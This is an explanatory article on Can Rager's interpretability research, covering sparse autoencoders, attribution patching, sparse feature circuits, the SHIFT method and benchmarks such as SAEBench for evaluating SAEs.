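# Can Rager's research on sparse feature circuits and the evaluation of sparse autoencoders

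## Who is Can Rager, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

Can Rager is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He studies language models, mostly using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's internal activity into parts that a person may be able to understand. He and his co-authors have looked for the parts that cause a given behaviour and have built tests of whether SAEs work as intended.

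Rager has a physics degree. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, he moved into interpretability through ARENA and AI Safety Camp. ARENA is a training course in the engineering side of the field, and AI Safety Camp has beginners carry out a project in teams. An early preprint of his was about automatically finding circuits, which are subnetworks of components that together cause a behaviour. Because of this preprint, he received $25,000 through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

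At the time of the proposal, circuit-finding methods described circuits in terms of neurons, but other researchers argued that one neuron often carries several features at once and that SAEs could separate them. The project would test whether circuits are easier to find and understand when described in terms of features instead. According to the premortem, feature circuits might prove hard to find or interpret, and even a successful method could become a "research dead-end" if nobody managed to develop it further. The proposal, which refers to Rager in the third person, also describes him as "relatively new to research". His collaborators were meant to make up for his inexperience, but David Bau, a professor with many PhD students, might be short of time, and Sam Marks, a postdoc in Bau's lab at Northeastern University, had a doctorate in mathematics and perhaps little engineering practice.

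The main result was *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which Rager later told his funders had won a spotlight at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers are still discussing the grant's question, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) favors neurons in its title. In summer 2024 Rager joined the MATS cohort, where he and Adam Karvonen started SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. He has kept working without an institution. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) lists him as "Independent" beside three co-authors from Northeastern, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, November 2025) gives him the same affiliation.

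### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in this work are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. At any point inside the model, the state for one token is a vector (a list of numbers) called the activation. In Pythia-70M, the small open model that Marks and colleagues studied, this vector has 512 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the residual stream after the last layer.

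The entries are hard to interpret one at a time. Marks and colleagues call any single coordinate of this kind a neuron, and most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a model with *n* dimensions can store far more than *n* concepts as directions, provided only a few are active on any one input.

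For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Anyone who knows the three arrows can still tell which feature is on, as long as only one is. If all three are on at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), the same result as when none are on. Recovering the features therefore depends on sparsity, and an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, compares this to compressed sensing, the reconstruction of a signal from few measurements when most of the signal is zero. The researchers had also considered preventing superposition by building models with sparse activations, but counterexamples persuaded them that this would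 not keep neurons from being polysemantic. The remaining option was to find the arrows in a model that already has them.

One way to find an arrow is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (this noun is plural, this one is not), and fits a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is positive for activations *x* with the property and negative for the others. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes that could recover the positions of the pieces almost perfectly from the activations of models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. But a probe needs labels, so it finds only properties that researchers thought to look for. It also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

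Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution, runs the model again and compares some measure of its behaviour before and after, such as the probability of "are" following "The teachers". If the probability falls sharply, the component mattered to that prediction. Setting the component to zero is simple, but the component may never be zero in ordinary operation. In some experiments, Marks and colleagues therefore replace components with their average over a dataset, which removes only what was particular to the input. They use zero when they have single inputs rather than contrasting pairs.

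### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for directions without labels. This is dictionary learning: the aim is a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set it out in *SAEBench*, the network has two steps and one training objective:

- Encoder: h = ReLU(Ex + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dh + c
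- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation. The matrix E and the offsets b turn it into a much longer vector h, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and its value is the latent's strength on this token. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, sums the results, and adds a constant c to get the reconstruction x̂. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues made h 64 times as long as x, so x has 512 entries and h has 32,768.

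The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent strengths times a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate copy. Training holds each column of D at length one. Otherwise, the network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the columns and halving the strengths.

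Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum of the latents' strengths is a workable substitute, but it makes those strengths too low, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a single latent points in exactly the right direction and its correct strength is 1. If h is its actual strength and λ is the weight of the penalty, the loss is (1 − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, h is 0.9, so the SAE understates the feature's strength even though the latent's direction is exactly right. Several newer designs exist largely to avoid this.

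The reconstruction always misses some of the activation. Marks and colleagues write x as the reconstruction plus an error term, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in their SAEs. They keep this error term in their circuits as a separate component that nobody can interpret.

### L0 and loss recovered

Two numbers usually accompany a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. It rests on the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it compares three runs:

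loss recovered = (H_rec − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these losses are 3.0, 3.3 and 10, the loss recovered is (3.3 − 10) / (3.0 − 10) = 6.7/7, or about 0.96. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and one no better than zeroing would score 0.

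The 0.96 score makes the SAE look better than it is, because almost any sensible reconstruction would score well against a baseline loss of 10, which is close to random guessing (picking uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8). The rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is sizable. In a forum exchange with Conmy, an interpretability researcher, a commenter pointed out that 0.3 on the Pile, a large text collection, is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Conmy granted that such a drop in performance is "not ideal", but thought it decisive only for someone who wants the SAE-equipped model to compete across all text. The SAE can be less accurate when it is used to explain a narrow task or monitor a model.

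The score also depends on where in the model the SAE sits. *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, lists results for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The SAEs for the attention output of layer 4 and the residual stream after layer 3 both recover 95 percent of the loss, but the first raises the model's loss by 0.01 and the second by 0.58. The percentages match because zeroing one attention output barely raises the loss, while zeroing the residual stream raises it a lot. Comparing SAEs from different places therefore requires the raw increase as well.

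Even a low L0 combined with a high loss recovered would not show that the latents mean anything, because the training loss does not measure meaning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation. This would be a lookup table, and a person reading it would learn nothing about how the model organises its knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on board-game models, where latents can be checked against the actual state of the board. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, yet the larger ones captured the board state better.

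In a separate step, a person (or another language model) reads the passages where a latent is most active and proposes a description of its meaning. This description may be wrong. Rager criticized the usual scores in a December 2024 Bluesky post (as canrager), writing that the field "has relied on imperfect proxy metrics".

### The dictionary_learning library

Most of the SAEs in this line of work were trained with dictionary_learning, an open-source Python package. It runs text through a language model, stores the activations from whichever component the user picks, and trains an SAE on random batches from that store, refilling it when it is half empty. It can also restart dead latents, which have stopped activating. Besides the basic SAE, it trains several variants. TopK keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each token, which sets L0 directly and removes the sparsity penalty. BatchTopK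 keeps an average of *k* latents per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than others. JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a learned threshold, and Gated SAEs compute separately which latents are active and how strongly.

The package's developers also released SAEs, trained on two billion tokens, for every attention output, MLP output and residual-stream position in Pythia-70M. Their statistics are fairly representative of SAEs at the time. Depending on the position, only 12 to 45 percent of the latents were active at least once in a sample of 8,192 tokens. The others were dead or activated too rarely to appear in the sample.

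In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, Karvonen recommends the library for experiments because a new type of SAE fits into a single file of about 350 lines. He estimates that training six SAEs of 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, takes about six hours on one consumer graphics card and costs around $1.20. He concedes that the library has fewer features than SAE Lens, a rival package, and does not suit very large models. The more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench came from the library. Outside this group, *sae for vlm*, the code for a project on models that handle both images and text, uses its SAE implementation.

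Rager clearly wrote SAE training code alongside the library's developers, but he is not one of its named authors. The package's page lists Marks, Karvonen and Mueller as its developers and asks users to cite those three, as the SAEBench paper does. In that paper's list of contributions, Karvonen and Rager "adapted the SAE training algorithms from" the library, meaning that they built on existing code. In the board-game paper, Karvonen and colleagues give Rager somewhat more credit. They write that he and Marks built and maintained "the basic framework for our dictionary learning work", and they name him among five people who implemented the training algorithms. They do not say whether that framework is the library, though their baseline training method comes from the library.

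## How can the parts of a model that cause a behaviour be found?

Ablating a component reveals whether a model needs it at all. Activation patching is more specific, because it measures whether a component carries the information that separates two inputs. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model picks the verb after "The teacher" or "The teachers". A suitable metric *m* is log P("are") − log P("is"), the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. In a third run, on "The teacher", one component *a* takes the value it had for "The teachers". The change in the metric is the component's indirect effect:

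IE = m(clean input, with a replaced by a_patch) − m(clean input)

If the swap raises *m* from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, so the component carries much of the information the model uses to tell singular from plural.

Each component needs its own run, which soon takes a lot of compute. About 1,900 latents are active on a typical token in Pythia-70M, based on the average L0 figures that Marks and colleagues list for their 19 SAEs on the model. Patching each latent separately in 300 six-token sentences would take more than three million runs, even though Pythia-70M is a tiny model.

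### Attribution patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments systematically. It treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), and an edge is the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC starts at the model's output, works backward layer by layer, and removes the edges that are not needed for the task. It recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand, but it still required a forward pass for every edge it tested.

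Later that year, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Syed and Rager proposed the combination and built the first prototypes, and Conmy, who had also worked on ACDC, suggested scoring edges instead of nodes. Let *e* be the activation on an edge and L the metric. For a small change in *e*, L changes by roughly the size of the change times the slope:

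L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

e_clean is the edge's activation on the original prompt, and e_corr is its activation on the altered ("corrupted") one. The absolute value of the last term is the edge's score. If an edge's activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the slope at 2 is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) computes this score for every edge, averages it over many prompt pairs and keeps the top *k* edges as the circuit.

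EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are. A node's input is the sum of the edges entering it, so the gradient is the same for all of those edges, and one backward pass computes the gradients for the whole model. ACDC needs many more passes, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that ACDC's forward passes grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

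They tested EAP on three tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the Greater-Than task, it completes a range of years with a later year, and in the docstring task, it completes the documentation of a Python function. They measured how many edges of the published circuit each method recovered for a given number of false positives. EAP did best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC on the third.

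It did so with a poor approximation. On the docstring task, the estimated effects explained only 27 percent of the variance in the effects from real activation patching and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice the real effects. EAP extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, so it overestimates the effect when the metric levels off on the way to the corrupted value. In the example above, the true effect might be 0.15 instead of 0.3. The estimates were worst for edges coming directly from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. EAP also fails completely with KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved, which ACDC's developers had recommended. KL divergence is zero on the unmodified run and cannot be negative, so it is at its minimum there and every slope is zero.

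A ranking can still be useful despite such errors, as long as the right edges end up near the top. Syed and colleagues still advised running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the docstring task. They also warned that the published circuits were imperfect, so a high score partly reflects agreement with earlier human judgement.

### When later components erase earlier ones

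Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes even less compute. A transformer multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to get a score (logit) for each possible next token. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, a researcher can multiply a single component's output by the same matrix to see which tokens' scores it appears to raise. This ignores the computation after the component, so it assumes that the component's output stays in the residual stream until the end of the model.

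Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this assumption fails. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer, and measured how much of each component's output was still present at later points using the projection ratio, a·b/‖b‖², where *b* is the component's output and *a* is the residual stream. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none is left. For one head in the first layer, it stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight third-layer heads were writing roughly the negative of the early head's output, and together they removed about 90 percent of it. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the input that determines what those six heads write, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding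 to the early head's output, not opposing it by coincidence.

DLA counts the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. If the early head adds 2 to the score for "bottom" and later heads subtract 1.8, DLA shows an effect of 2 for the early head, although the net effect is 0.2. The researchers built prompts to expose this problem, including "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to DLA, the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. Other heads with high DLA values lost them in the same test.

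This example involves one head in one small model, and the paper does not show how common erasure is. Janiak and colleagues recommended using varied prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which lets later components respond to the change.

### Sparse feature circuits

EAP finds heads and MLPs, which usually have several functions each, so the resulting circuit may be correct but explain little. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues applied the same kind of estimate to SAE latents.

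The researchers first replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus its error term. This leaves the model's output unchanged and makes each latent and error term a node whose effect can be estimated. If the error were allowed to change with the latents, it would cancel any change in a latent, and every latent's gradient would be zero. They therefore held the error fixed when computing those gradients.

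Next, they ran the model on pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimated every node's indirect effect. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients instead, which takes the slope at ten points between the two values and averages them:

IE ≈ (average slope between a_clean and a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

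This handles nonlinear effects better but takes more computation, because nodes that feed into one another have to be computed separately. They averaged each node's effect over the examples and kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold.

The researchers estimated the effects of edges last. An edge's estimated effect is the product of the change in the earlier node, the slope of the later node with respect to the earlier one, and the slope of the metric with respect to the later node. When an edge connects two points in the residual stream, part of this effect passes through the attention layer or MLP between them, which has its own edges. The researchers subtracted that part to avoid counting it twice, then applied a second threshold.

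They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, from simple cases ("The parents" → "are") to sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars" → "have". Their main score was faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when every node outside the circuit takes its average value, and m(∅) is the score when all nodes do. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1. About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 to explain half. Removing only a few nodes from the feature circuits also destroyed the models' ability to do the task, whereas the same result took hundreds or thousands of neurons.

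These figures make the latents look somewhat better than they are. An error term is a whole vector, so one error node can hold far more information than one neuron, and removing the residual-stream error terms badly damaged the circuits. The researchers also left out the first third of each circuit when scoring it, because early nodes respond to specific words that did not recur in the test sentences.

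The circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and explained less of the models' behaviour. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", they examined 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Each circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the end of the relative clause and carried the subject's number forward to it, and a third group promoted the matching verb form. Together, these latents suggest a plausible algorithm for that part of the behaviour.

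The argument for using latents also rested on their readability. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of individual units from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random latents 53, and important latents from the agreement circuit 62.

The same method can run without anyone choosing a behaviour. The researchers grouped passages from the Pile, for instance by the similarity of the training gradients they produced, so that each group might reflect one thing the model does. They then computed a circuit for each group, using the probability of the correct next token as the metric and zero in place of a second input, which produced thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M. One group consisted of sequences that go up by one, such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Although this looked like a single skill, its circuit contained several mechanisms. It combined latents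 for succession in general with others that recognised a pattern like "A3 … A" and copied the 3, so that the model could predict 4. Most of the thousands of circuits have no labels, and the researchers called evaluating them an open problem.

### SHIFT: removing a cue that a classifier should not use

Classifiers often rely on a cue that happens to match the labels in training. SHIFT, the most practical result, corrects this using a person's judgement, whereas most remedies need extra labelled data in which the cue does not match the label. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on *Bias in Bios*, a set of professional biographies, and kept only male professors and female nurses for training. Gender then predicted profession perfectly, so the labels did not show which of the two the classifier was meant to learn.

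The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and found the circuit behind the classifier's answers. They then examined every latent in the circuit and zeroed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the edited model.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "profession" is the percentage of answers that were correct, "gender" is the percentage that matched the person's gender (50 is ideal), and "worst" is the accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

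| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
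| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The last row is the upper bound, a classifier that had the labels SHIFT does without. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched that classifier in both models. Retraining made much more difference in Gemma, where removing the latents had also made the classifier worse at identifying profession. Without retraining, SHIFT did worse on Gemma than concept bottleneck probing, which gives the classifier only the similarity between the text and a list of chosen concepts. Removing neurons failed even when the researchers used balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons most involved in gender also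 helped identify profession.

SHIFT is limited by the quality of the SAE it uses. If one latent mixes gender with profession, a person can't remove the gender information without also losing information about profession. SHIFT also can't remove anything the SAE leaves in its error term. Different people may label the same latent differently. The experiment made judging latents easier, because the researchers had planted the cue themselves and gendered language is easy to recognise. Latents for a subtler cue would be harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues later automated the judging step and turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs.

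### What later tests changed

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later traced most of attribution patching's error to curvature in the network downstream of the patched component. For the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the full range of true effects. In GPT-2, the method ranked one head 27th when its true rank was 7th. Their correction, which estimates the curvature at several points, reduced the error on GPT-2's IOI task from 18 to 3 percent, about as well as integrated gradients did. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error only from 53 to 49 percent. Most of these tests were on heads and neurons, and Zhang and Wang left the extra curvature that an SAE's encoder introduces to future work.

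Later results support the choice of integrated gradients. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared circuit-finding methods using the faithfulness formula from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They scored each method by how far its faithfulness was from 1 across ten circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0. On the IOI task in the half-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, random circuits scored 0.72, EAP 0.15, and EAP with the integrated gradients of Marks and colleagues 0.01. A variant that interpolates between inputs and needs less compute scored 0.02 and did best on average over all tasks. Exact activation patching scored only 0.49. It needs so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples, and it also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025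 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, reports further gains from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

SAE latents did less well in a separate part of the benchmark, where Mueller and colleagues looked for the place where a model stores a known variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. They copied the candidate features from one question's run into another's and checked whether this changed the output as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B, the prediction held 88 percent of the time for directions trained with labels for this purpose, 82 percent for ordinary neurons and 70 percent for SAE latents. On most other tasks, too, latents were no better than neurons. This is compatible with the SHIFT result, since the benchmark supplies the concept in advance, while SHIFT is for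 finding cues that nobody has labelled. But it is evidence against treating latents as the natural units of a model. Mueller, Belinkov and Bau worked on both the benchmark and *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

Rager and several of those colleagues had already treated the choice of unit as unsettled. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey Rager co-wrote, defines a mediator as any unit through which an input affects the output. Neurons and heads are part of the model and easy to search exhaustively. SAE latents are often more readable, but they come from an extra trained module and show only correlations until someone intervenes on them. The survey recommends choosing the unit to suit the purpose of a study, looking for new kinds that are readable and need little compute, and comparing them on standard tests.

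The comparison with neurons in *Sparse Feature Circuits* has held up least well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B, but uses the units of the MLP's hidden layer as neurons, whereas Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. The hidden layer is wider, and a nonlinear function acts on each of its units separately, which encourages features to line up with individual units. Using these units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which computes gradients using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, with no SAE to train and no error terms.

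Latents may still be easier to interpret, but the crowdworker ratings don't show whether they are, because the neurons in that study were not chosen from the hidden layer in this way. The 2026 experiments offer some evidence that hidden-layer neurons can be interpretable too. When the model answered a question that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the answer.

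## How can one tell whether a sparse autoencoder is good?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers cannot compare an SAE's latents with the right answers. They can measure L0 and loss recovered, but an SAE can do well on both with latents that mean nothing. In 2024, Rager and his co-authors began looking for better tests, starting with models of board games, where a program can check every answer. They then moved to language models and measured whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. In 2025, they released a benchmark with eight metrics.

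### Board games

In the board-game paper, Karvonen and colleagues used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Probes had shown that both models represent where the pieces are. True-or-false statements such as "a knight is on f3" describe each position, and there are 768 of them for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways.

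Coverage measures whether each fact has its own latent. A latent counts as "on" when its strength is above some fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a fact is the share of "on" positions where the fact is true, and its recall is the share of positions with that fact where the latent is on. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 120 positions have a knight on f3, and a latent is on in 90 of those and 10 others, its precision is 90/100 = 0.9, its recall is 90/120 = 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82. Coverage is the best F1 any latent reaches for each fact, averaged over all facts.

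Some latents are on only when several pieces stand in a common arrangement. They have low recall for any single fact but reveal several squares at once, which the board reconstruction score reflects. The researchers used 1,000 games to find the facts that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever one of its latents was on, and calculated F1 for the whole board.

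| Best score | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the latents reveal most of the board, but few facts about the board have their own latent. The probes had an advantage because they were trained with labels, and their scores show that the models contain information that the SAEs miss. Even a latent that is always on gets some F1 score for a common fact, so the coverage of 0.27 for a random Othello model is less surprising than it looks.

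The paper also introduced p-annealing, a training method in which the sparsity penalty raises each latent's strength to a power *p*. This power falls from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty gets closer to counting active latents. Standard SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50 percent more compute per forward pass.

On both scores, an SAE gets credit only for finding facts the researchers thought to list. Ordinary text also has no board to check the SAE's features against.

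### Removing one concept at a time

Some text comes with labels for concepts, such as the profession of the person in a biography. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues used such labels to test whether an SAE has separate latents for separate concepts.

Their first metric, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), automates SHIFT. The classifier again learns from biographies of male professors and female nurses, but no person picks the latents to remove. Instead, the researchers train a probe for gender and rank the latents by their contribution to it. A latent's contribution is the product of two numbers: how closely its direction matches the probe's, and how much its average strength differs between men and women. They set the top *N* latents to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

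SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased baseline) / (upper bound − biased baseline)

The baseline is the classifier's accuracy before ablation, and the upper bound is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 and the upper bound is 0.90, SCR is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, which means the SAE made it possible to recover two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the cue.

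Contrary to expectation, classifiers trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession rather than gender, so the researchers reversed the task and removed profession to improve the classification of gender. In the best result for professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64 to 83 percent, while accuracy on profession fell from 86 to 65 percent.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only texts sorted into classes, such as five professions, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. The researchers train one probe per class. For each class, they ablate the latents that contribute most to its probe and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. The TPP score is the accuracy loss in the targeted probes minus the loss in the others, so it is high when each class has its own latents.

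The definition of TPP changed between papers. The 2024 formula subtracts the largest accuracy loss among the other probes from the largest among the targeted probes, while the SAEBench formula uses the mean losses. Suppose there are two classes, and ablating their latents lowers the accuracy of the targeted probes by 0.30 and 0.10 and that of the other probes by 0.02 and 0.12. The first formula gives 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, and the second gives 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13, so TPP scores from the two papers are not comparable. Both papers also give the change as accuracy after ablation minus accuracy before, which would make good scores negative. Higher scores are treated as better in both, so the intended change must be accuracy before ablation minus accuracy after.

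As a sanity check, Karvonen and colleagues measured whether SCR and TPP scores rise as an SAE trains. They followed six TopK and six standard SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B over 200 million tokens, ablating up to 50 latents. Both scores rose on average, and SCR reached 85 percent of its final value within the first 20 million tokens. These tests also used a language model to judge whether each latent was related to the concept. Without the judge, an untrained standard SAE scored fairly well on TPP. The researchers attributed this to its 9,000 active latents per token, far more than the activation's 2,304 dimensions.

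Another weakness of the check is that the researchers had no principled way to choose *N*, so they increased it until the SAEs' scores differed significantly. This makes it less impressive that the metrics could distinguish between SAEs. The researchers recommended using SCR and TPP only as part of a broader set of tests.

### SAEBench

That broader set was SAEBench, for which Karvonen and Rager implemented SCR, TPP and RAVEL themselves. It has eight metrics:

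| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one replaces it |
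| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about an entity (the country Paris is in) but not another (the language spoken there) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but not knowledge of other subjects |
| SCR | Whether ablating a cue's latents stops a classifier from relying on it |
| TPP | Whether ablating one class's latents harms only that class's probe |

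Absorption happens because training favours sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" latent can use one fewer active latent by keeping its "mammal" latent off for pigs. The "mammal" latent then activates for mammals other than pigs, and a person reading its examples could easily miss the exception.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, mostly on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries, gave the most distinctive results. The first 2,000 latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 8,000. This nesting pushes general concepts into the early latents and makes it harder for specific latents to absorb them.

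At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. A researcher who looked only at L0 and loss recovered would therefore have picked a different SAE. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead grew with the number of latents, while most other architectures got worse at separating concepts, possibly because one concept was split among many latents. But the lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and they had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M. The researchers suspected that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work.

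SAEBench deliberately does not combine its metrics into one score. People use SAEs for different purposes, and the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary. The paper also acknowledges that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which it keeps for variety. A high score on an SAEBench task therefore means that an SAE does better than other SAEs, though a simpler method may still do better.

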